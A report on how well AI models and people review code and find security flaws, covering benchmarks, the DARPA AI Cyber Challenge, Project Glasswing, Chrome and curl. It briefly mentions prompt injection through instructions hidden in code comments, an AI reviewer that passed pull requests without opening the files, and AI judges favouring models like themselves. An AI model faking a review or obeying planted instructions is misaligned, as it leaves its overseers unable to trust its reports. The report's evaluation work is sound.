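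The leader of Martian's online test has also changed. The blogger shmulc points out in *Stop “Vibe Merging”* that in early 2026 a small company called Baz had an F1 of 52.5%, slightly higher than CodeRabbit's, but from only 790 pull requests to CodeRabbit's nearly 300,000. By 30 July, Butler (2026) reported an F1 of 60.8% for Greptile in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*. Qodo has also claimed first place on Martian's benchmark, with 64.3%. Each tool in the online test reviews its own customers' code, so a higher score could reflect easier changes or more obliging developers.

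Results from these tests are more consistent on how a tool behaves than on how it ranks. Graphite, for example, had high precision and very low recall in all three fixed-list tests: 75% and 9% in Martian's, 67% and 7.5% in Entelligence's, and 50% and 3% in Tenki's. A buyer can be fairly confident that Graphite will make few comments and miss most faults.

### People and models on the same code

None of the figures above show whether a model reviews better than a person. The bugs in Airbnb's code and in *CR-Bench-v2* had all got past whatever review the projects did, so the people who reviewed those changes would score zero. The 33% and 52.5% are more like estimates of the share of missed bugs an AI reviewer could have caught. A comparison needs people and models to review the same code, with bugs that neither is already known to have missed.

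OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the altered code. They could run it, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

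Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the people planting the bugs were told to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and partly to their unfamiliarity with some of the libraries. They thought some people could surely have done better than the models.

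Other contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. They often deleted its comments, more often than they added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Their reviews were also more comprehensive than those of people working without help.

A second experiment was less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted problems, most of which affected maintainability rather than function. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the problems. Those who started with a review from GPT-4 found the same median share, even though GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the problems on average. The developers given these reviews kept most of GPT-4's comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found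 little else. They reported more minor issues than those working alone but were no better at finding serious ones. In one program, GPT-4 failed to notice that a function converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

In one study, some participants received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly all of it but still finished no faster than people working alone, because they had to understand and check each comment. The researchers suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own.

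The two experiments can be reconciled because in both, people who started from a model's review added little to it, so the team's detection rate depended heavily on the model's. CriticGPT found more faults than the contractors did, so working from its reviews improved their detection rate. GPT-4 found fewer faults than the developers in Tufano's experiment did, and its review seems to have distracted them from faults they would otherwise have noticed.

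Later studies on real pull requests compare review comments from people and models, but don't measure how many faults each misses. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised many issues that the people hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human suggestions did.

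Companies that tried AI review did not necessarily need less human review. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a deployment in which the number of human comments per pull request did not fall significantly and pull requests took longer to close overall. The delay might be a good sign if developers were fixing problems that the tool had found. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI review, but that this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

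None of these studies compares experienced maintainers with a 2026 agent that has access to the whole repository, giving both the same instructions and the same planted faults. GPT-5.5's 52.5% at Airbnb is not directly comparable to the 46% and 61% of people who found the two website flaws when asked to look for security problems. Those people were looking for simple flaws in 160 lines of code, while the agents were looking for flaws that a company's own staff had missed in its production system.

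There is some indirect evidence about which faults models and human reviewers each overlook. All three models at Airbnb consistently missed errors in business rules and leaks of data that the company treats as confidential but doesn't mark that way in the code. They also missed outdated libraries with known vulnerabilities, which an ordinary lookup tool can catch. People are also poor at catching errors in business rules, as the negative holiday purchase showed, but an employee who knows which data are confidential could notice a leak that the models can't recognise. Agents may be better than people at finding faults that only become apparent after running the code or reading many files, which Chromium OS's human reviewers were worst at finding.

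### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents are now good enough to replace mandatory human review for most changes. It draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It contends that agents can find defects, enforce style, and explain changes to the rest of the team more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit of that time shrinks as agents catch more of the faults.

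Monperrus is particularly critical of the common compromise in which an AI writes the code and a person must approve it. He argues that people will approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, and that the review queue will grow as agents write faster. The point about the queue is hard to dispute, because careful review is slow. The claim about careless approval is less certain. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, people spent more time on code they thought an AI had written, although nobody measured whether they found more faults.

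*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in a set of popular GitHub projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment.

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that agents find defects well enough. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best agents resolve more than 80% of the issues. But those agents receive a description of the bug, which a reviewer doesn't have. *CR-Bench-v2* uses bugs from the same collection, and the best reviewers found only a third of them. The models differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a high repair score doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

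Monperrus also cites the Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* as evidence that people rarely catch deep errors, but that paper's best-known figure is a share of review comments, not the share of bugs that reviewers catch. Monperrus calls agent reviews "deterministic", whereas Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri warn that the same model with the same instructions can find different vulnerabilities on different runs.

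Monperrus answers five objections:

- **Agents may silently approve a faulty change.** Monperrus would run several independent agents, require them to agree, and train them to admit uncertainty. This helps only if the agents miss different faults.
- **A model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability that it tends to write.** The proposed remedy is a separate model that specialises in security.
- **An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in a comment or a piece of text in the code.** Monperrus accepts that no complete defence exists, and that human reviewers don't have this weakness.
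- **Agents may not understand a system's long-term design.** Monperrus replies that pull-request reviews rarely deal with design anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are a better place for it.
- **Someone has to be accountable for harm to users.** Monperrus would handle ethical questions when setting requirements and when monitoring the released product.

The last two answers still require human judgement, but at another stage of the work. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. For everything else, people would step in when an agent reports that it is unsure. That safeguard would not have helped with the 12 pull requests at Airbnb that Opus 4.7 passed without opening a file.

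## Choosing a reviewer when another model wrote the code

A team that uses an AI model to write code can ask the same model to review it, ask a different one, or run a conventional tool such as a static analyser. The same model is the easiest to use, but it might overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has given the same 80 tasks to more than 100 models. The tasks cover four kinds of security flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. Each task is a single function with a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model fills the gap without any instructions about security. In a database lookup, for example, it can safely keep the user's text separate from the command or paste it in, which allows SQL injection. Veracode's own scanner then checks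 the result.

In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, the 11 newest models wrote secure code in 56% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, did so in 68%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing a record 73%. The company gave the previous high as 68%, but according to its July report, GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% a year earlier. The one-point lead over that score amounts to about one of the 80 tasks. The October average also covers 18 models instead of 11, so the rise may come from stronger models being added.

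The scores vary much more by type of flaw than by model:

| Flaw the code had to avoid | Secure, July 2026 | Secure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection (users can insert false entries into a log) | 12.4% | 12.6% |

The October figures in this table come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, by the blogger Vonk (2026), who noticed that they average about 50%, not the headline 62%. Each type of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the two averages are unlikely to come from the same models. July's figures have a similar gap. The headline probably covers only the newest models, while the breakdown includes models going back to 2023. If so, the newest models may have improved at avoiding cross-site scripting by much more than the three points in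 the table.

Models can avoid SQL injection by always using the safe kind of database command. Avoiding log injection depends on whether a value came from a user, which a model often can't determine from a single function. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the test covers models on their own, not agents with other tools or human reviewers. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) suggests that models learn insecure practices from old public code, especially in Java, where only 29% of their answers were secure.

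Agents that can explore a whole project still write insecure code. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recreated 105 situations in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability into an open-source C or C++ project, and gave the same work to five agents, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best agent produced a solution that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of the tasks. The other 76% includes solutions that didn't work, so it isn't a vulnerability rate.

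More recent agents have been tested on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) that covers 79 types of weakness. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran that year's leading models on it and found that they wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks. All of these tests deliberately use tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, so everyday code is probably insecure less often.

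### Models reviewing their own vulnerable code

For *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write code for 50 security-sensitive tasks each. Their company's analysis tool flagged 162 of the 250 results as vulnerable. For 90 of these, it also found a specific number that would trigger the flaw, using Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions.

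A typical flaw occurs when a C program reserves memory for *n* four-byte integers. If the program computes 4 × *n* in 32 bits, the result wraps around to zero at 2³². For *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the correct result is 2³² + 4, but the program gets 4. It then reserves space for one integer and may write more than a billion integers there.

The researchers gave each proved case back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review timed out. In the other 89, the models recognised 70 pieces of code as vulnerable, or 78.7%:

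| Model | Own vulnerable code recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

These are old models, but the experiment suggests that being able to recognise a flaw is not enough to avoid it, since each model usually recognised the mistake it had just made. Telling the models in advance to follow good security practice and guard against this kind of overflow only reduced the share of flagged code from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review may work better because the model no longer has to make the function work at the same time. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, people also found many more security flaws when told to look for them.

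However, all 89 pieces of code were vulnerable, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. Mistral Large could have earned its perfect score by being an excellent reviewer or by answering "vulnerable" every time. False alarms are a realistic concern, given how many correct solutions GPT-4o rejected in Jin and Chen's experiment.

Some of the 19 misses may also be defensible, because the proofs of overflow assume 32-bit arithmetic. On a modern 64-bit computer, the multiplication in the example would normally give the right answer. But Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven of the vulnerabilities they had found and succeeded with six.

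### Finding and repairing mistakes in nearly correct programs

An overflow is a well-known type of flaw, but many bugs are specific to one program. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find such bugs in 173 AI-written solutions to programming-contest problems. Each solution passed some of the contest's official tests but failed others, often because it mishandled an unusual input or had a limit that was off by one.

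Twelve models first had to judge whether each program was correct. On average, they recognised 71.4% of the programs as faulty, with rates from 40% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 85% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Every program was faulty, so again this figure doesn't measure false alarms. The models also had to supply an input that made the program fail, along with the correct output, which they couldn't do just by labelling every program faulty. On average, they succeeded at both steps 49.9% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 75.1% of the time.

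The model that was best at writing code was not the best at reviewing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the contest problems but recognised and demonstrated only 48% of the faults. Opus 4.6 solved 74% of the problems but demonstrated far more of the faults. A team that chooses a reviewer by its coding score could therefore choose the wrong one.

Telling a model that a program was faulty only partly made up for its failure to notice the fault. The models wrote a test that exposed the fault 71% of the time when they had recognised it themselves, but only 34% of the time when they had judged the program correct and the researchers then told them it was faulty.

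In the repair experiment, 11 models knew that each program was faulty and had to fix it. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Help with the repair | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No test | 47.6% |
| A test that the model had written in an earlier session | 45.9% |
| A test that the model wrote just before the repair | 41.6% |

Tests usually help programmers find bugs, but many of the models' tests were wrong or didn't expose the fault, and these misled the models. Even when both tests were good, the models repaired 57.8% of the programs with the earlier test, 64.2% with the new one and 63.9% with none. *VIBEPASS*, a summary of the research by Salesforce, where most of the team works, reports large differences between models. When the tests were good, GPT-5.2-Codex did 17 points better with its new test than its earlier one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did 28 points worse.

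The experiment was designed to measure reasoning. A coding agent that can run the program would at least notice if its test exposed nothing, so these repair rates may underestimate what agents can do.

### Asking a model to improve its own work

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it, sometimes several times. The result is often better than the first draft but costs more. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that few compared methods at equal cost.

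He therefore ran his own comparison, giving each method the same number of model calls (4, 8 or 16). The baseline was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes several solutions and an automatic ranking picks one. Best-of-*n* matched or beat self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures of complexity, security and quality that the ranking did not directly optimise. It did equally well against a separate AI reviewer. Much of the apparent benefit of criticism may therefore come from making more attempts.

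However, best-of-*n* sampling is an alternative only when a model is writing new code. A team that has received a finished pull request still needs a reviewer. Kadam also measured the quality of the final code, not how many faults the reviewer found.

Another method feeds warnings from a static analyser back to the model until it resolves them. Its only advantage over best-of-*n* sampling was fewer warnings. An AI judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models, and on one set of programming tasks the share of correct solutions fell by up to 10 points. That drop did not appear on contest problems published after the models' training, so it may be limited to the older tasks, which the models had probably seen before. But the lower ratings suggest that a model can remove warnings without improving the code.

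Research on security repairs has also had mixed results. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes one study in which GPT-4o tried to fix its own C code and often added vulnerabilities to safe code. In another, a conventional analyser found the vulnerabilities, and models repaired them more successfully when GPT-4o explained the analyser's warnings than when they received the raw output.

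### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 21.3% of faults, as the models did with their own code in *Broken by Default*. If the reviewers' misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 4.5% of the time on average (0.213 × 0.213). If they always miss the same faults, that figure is 21.3%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. The general formula is:

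P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed)

A second reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't show what share of the first reviewer's missed faults it will find. If the first reviewer misses 213 of 1,000 faults, a second reviewer that finds 80% of all faults but only 20% of those 213 would leave about 170 undetected. One that finds 70% of all faults but 60% of the 213 would leave about 85, so it is the better choice despite its lower overall detection rate.

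Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software safer, they sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the teams make independent mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

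The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, far more often than independent mistakes would explain. On some inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students had sometimes made the same mistake, and sometimes different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

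Reviewers can therefore have correlated errors without sharing any information, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose 80 of 100 faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of these, while the other 20 are hard and each reviewer misses 86.5%. Each reviewer misses 21.3 faults on average, as before. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the two reviewers miss an average of 0.2 easy faults and 15 hard ones in common. The joint miss rate is about 15%, more than three times the 4.5% expected if their misses were independent across all 100 faults.

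Another reason language models may make the same mistakes is that they learn from much of the same public text and code. If one model writes the weather station's function assuming that hours are never negative, another model with similar training may make the same assumption when it reads the code.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

Most measurements of this overlap come from multiple-choice questions, not code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the total. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so choosing a model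 from another company doesn't guarantee a different set of mistakes.

More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong. If a team replaces both reviewers with better ones, each might therefore miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults they still miss might be the same ones.

Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The test was small and exploratory, and the overlap was not statistically significant, but it illustrates why agreement between two companies' models doesn't prove that they are right.

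A related problem is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues found that AI judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own. In code review, a similar bias could make a reviewer too willing to approve code from a closely related model.

None of this shows how often two code reviewers miss the same fault. The value of a second reviewer depends on how often it is wrong on the same questions as the first, and agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure that. Two models could always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, but rarely be wrong on the same question.

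### What each alternative adds

There is little evidence on how much a team gains by choosing a reviewer from another model family. A direct test would have several models review the same code, including code each of them wrote, and compare the faults they missed. *Broken by Default* came close, but did not give the six cases GPT-4o missed to Mistral Large or any other model. *VIBEPASS* included programs written by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models and tested reviewers from all three companies, but did not report whether the reviewers did better on other companies' code.

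The Airbnb test suggests that a different model can help with some faults, such as the one that GPT-5.5 recognised and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed, but not with the business-rule errors that all three models missed.

A fresh context means a new session in which the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the code. This might stop a model from repeating its earlier reasoning. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui found that models often failed to correct a mistake in their own previous answer but could correct the same mistake when a user presented it. The study did not test code review. In *VIBEPASS*, however, good tests from the same session worked better for repairs, on average, than good tests from an earlier one. A new session may help a model notice a mistake but leave out information it needs to fix it.

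Conventional analysis tools and language models miss different flaws, but the conventional tools can miss many. Blain and Noiseux ran six established tools on the code in their experiment, and together these caught only 2 of the 90 proved vulnerabilities. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, caught none. The models had recognised 70 of 89. However, the researchers' company sells a competing approach and had used its own tool to select the 90 cases, most of which involved overflows that the other tools were not designed to detect.

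Veracode's test has the opposite bias. The company chose flaws its scanner detects accurately, so the scanner would look very good on the same tasks. A fair comparison would need a list of faults neither tool had produced. A conventional tool is most useful for flaws that it was built to find and that the model often misses, such as the outdated libraries at Airbnb.

Livshits argues that checking AI-written code with more AI will never be enough, even when a different model does the checking. The most valuable vulnerabilities often depend on a rare combination of conditions, and a checker with a limited budget can't explore every combination. An attacker may have a stronger model or more time, and code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. This is a good argument against treating a clean review as proof that code is safe, but a weaker one against using AI reviewers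 at all, because human reviewers and conventional testing have limited budgets too.

Livshits would prefer to prevent vulnerabilities while the model is writing, by enforcing rules such as a bounds check before every array access. That check would have stopped the weather station from reading memory outside its array. But the holiday program would still have accepted a negative purchase unless someone had thought to write a rule against it.

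## Searching a whole codebase for security flaws

Rules that constrain a model while it writes can't help with the code that a project already has. To find the flaws in that code, someone has to search all of it. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has 176,000 lines of code, and the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. An auditor searching a whole codebase has no diff to show where to start or stop. Nobody knows how many flaws the code contains, so an auditor who has found ten can't tell how many remain.

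A reported security flaw is only a candidate until someone confirms it, but security flaws are often easier to confirm than other faults. If a proof of concept crashes the program or triggers a sanitizer, nobody has to guess what the programmer intended.

### How models, fuzzers and static analysis work together

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven finalists. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

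Every finalist used fuzzing. A fuzzer needs some starting inputs to vary and a harness, which is a small program that passes inputs to one part of the software. Random variation seldom produces a valid PDF or spreadsheet, so the software may reject nearly every input before running its more complex code. A language model can read the code that handles the format and write a script that generates valid files. If the fuzzer stops reaching new code, the model can look for the condition that blocks it.

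Most finalists also had models search the source code directly. Static analysis and lists of risky functions helped pick out suspicious places, and the models discarded the unlikely ones. For each remaining place, an agent then tried to write an input that triggered the suspected flaw. If the input failed, the fuzzer could use it as a new starting point. The fuzzer's record of which code it had reached also helped the model decide what to try next.

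The systems also had to recognise duplicates, because a single flaw can cause many crashes. One finalist produced more than 1,200 PoCs for the same planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, including curl and Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, drawing on past vulnerabilities, so that models could not recall the answers from training. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 covered a whole codebase and 32 covered a single change. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, though the code might contain real ones. A patch earned up to six points and a PoC up to two, with fewer points for late submissions and a penalty for inaccurate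 ones.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Two sets of percentages for this result are in circulation because the competition's administrator reviewed the number of planted flaws and corrected it from 70 to 63. The original count gave 77% found and 61% patched, and the corrected count gives 86% and 68%. An editor's note on DARPA's page explains the correction but doesn't identify the seven flaws that were dropped. One sentence on the corrected page still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but 43 of 54 is 80%.

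The 86% is a real detection rate, because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. But it combines seven systems, so it doesn't show how many flaws a user of any one of them would find. Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same tasks, using only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and it found 34 of the 63. The competitors found 22 that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java projects, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23. The researchers mostly credit the language models for these 22 finds, though 15 were in single-change tasks, where the diff showed the models where to look.

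Some systems also missed flaws that the ordinary fuzzer could find, often for simple practical reasons. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 MB each, enough to exhaust the disk or memory of some systems. The second- and third-place teams' systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only the basic techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

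The organisers also tested whether the systems could recognise false reports. They sent out 13 warnings like those from a static analyser, 8 of them valid and 5 invalid. Some systems looked for a PoC that matched the warning, which could confirm a flaw but not rule one out. The winning system wrongly matched its PoCs to two of the invalid warnings. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

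DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per competition task, but this is not the cost of finding a flaw, and it is unclear what DARPA counts as a task. The winner alone spent about $103,000, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, the average across the 53 projects in the final would be $279 per team per project. DARPA therefore probably counts something smaller than a project as a task, or leaves out some costs.

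The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public for fear of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

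Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms had assessed |
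| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers had responded to |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers had since fixed |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes findings that appear high or critical in severity, so the unreviewed candidates may have a different error rate. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

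According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" findings also include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code rarely runs. Some November totals were lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

The models tend to overstate how serious their findings are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings in open-source code that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical in severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

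Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's high confirmation rate. In September, the ledger listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. However, a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was wrong, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if it replaces the entry with an edited one.

### Chrome

Google has searched its Chrome browser with AI on a similar scale. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that look for vulnerabilities using Chrome's full history of changes and past flaws. A separate "critic" agent checks their work against developers' notes on which parts of the program should trust each other. Google runs the search repeatedly because a model can find different flaws each time. One flaw it found had been in the code for more than 13 years and would have let an attacker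 who had already taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Chrome 151 included another 370 security fixes (Google, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, 2026), and Chrome 152 included 327 (Google, 2026). By the end of July, the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

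These are counts of fixes, and Google doesn't say how many of the flaws its own AI found. By March, outside researchers had sent in more bug reports than in all of 2025, and one of the critical flaws fixed in Chrome 152 earned its discoverer $25,000. Google also still uses fuzzing, which it finds especially good at exposing bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code.

### curl

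The results for curl were less dramatic at first. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos ran for the project in May. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had expected a long list. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented limitations, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms.

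Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, though he acknowledged those tools had easier bugs to find. The project had also used fuzzing and static analysis for years. Mythos's short list of findings could therefore mean it was no better than the earlier tools, or that curl had fewer flaws left.

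Later discoveries show that Mythos did not find every flaw in curl. In June, a security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, one of which the project treated as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The Mythos report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes one, reported in August, that affected every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. It was therefore in the code that Mythos scanned.

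In September, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, found a high-severity flaw in curl, only the project's third since 2021. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. But when the service sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, they accepted only five, all of low severity, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

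The scanner's precision on these 45 reports was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real bugs. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. The 91% is close to the 94.2% that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic, but the two figures are based on different definitions and findings.

### Why a count of findings isn't a detection rate

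These projects show that models can find flaws that people missed. Chrome's 13-year-old flaw had survived human review and testing, and curl is one of the most thoroughly checked C programs. But the detection rate can't be calculated, because the total number of flaws in a real project is unknown. A search that finds 50 flaws has a detection rate of 83% if the code had 60 and 5% if it had 1,000.

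A large count may mean that a model is good at finding flaws, that the code had many of them, or that someone paid for many searches. A small count is just as ambiguous, as curl's experience showed. The counts also can't show whether models are better than people because, like the Airbnb test, they cover only flaws that human reviewers had already missed.

Later discoveries can at least show that an earlier search was incomplete. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. If that was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 found at most 27. If all 271 were already in the code Opus 4.6 searched, its detection rate was at most about 9% (27 of 298). The true rate could be much lower, because Mythos Preview may have missed many flaws too. It could also be higher if some of the 271 were introduced after Opus 4.6's search, or if Mozilla searched more thoroughly the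 second time.

### Maintainers can't keep up

False reports used to be the main complaint about AI-assisted security research. At curl, they have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026, but credible reports have increased. According to figures from Stenberg's blog post *The pressure*, quoted in Willison (2026), curl was receiving more than one security report a day by May, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. AI has played some part in every report in the past few months.

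Even correct reports take time to deal with. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. Many describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, so fixing them protects few people. But the maintainers can't ignore the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that by mid-November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year.

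The work has displaced other tasks. In June, Stenberg apologised in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* for not having merged more of the waiting pull requests. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, giving the maintainers time to review changes and improve the documentation. Since late October, it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users receive the fix.

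Anthropic has run into the same limit. It calls human review the "rate limiting step" in reporting its findings, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. By November, the share had risen to 12%. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every patch, so these figures probably understate how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Delays also waste effort. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

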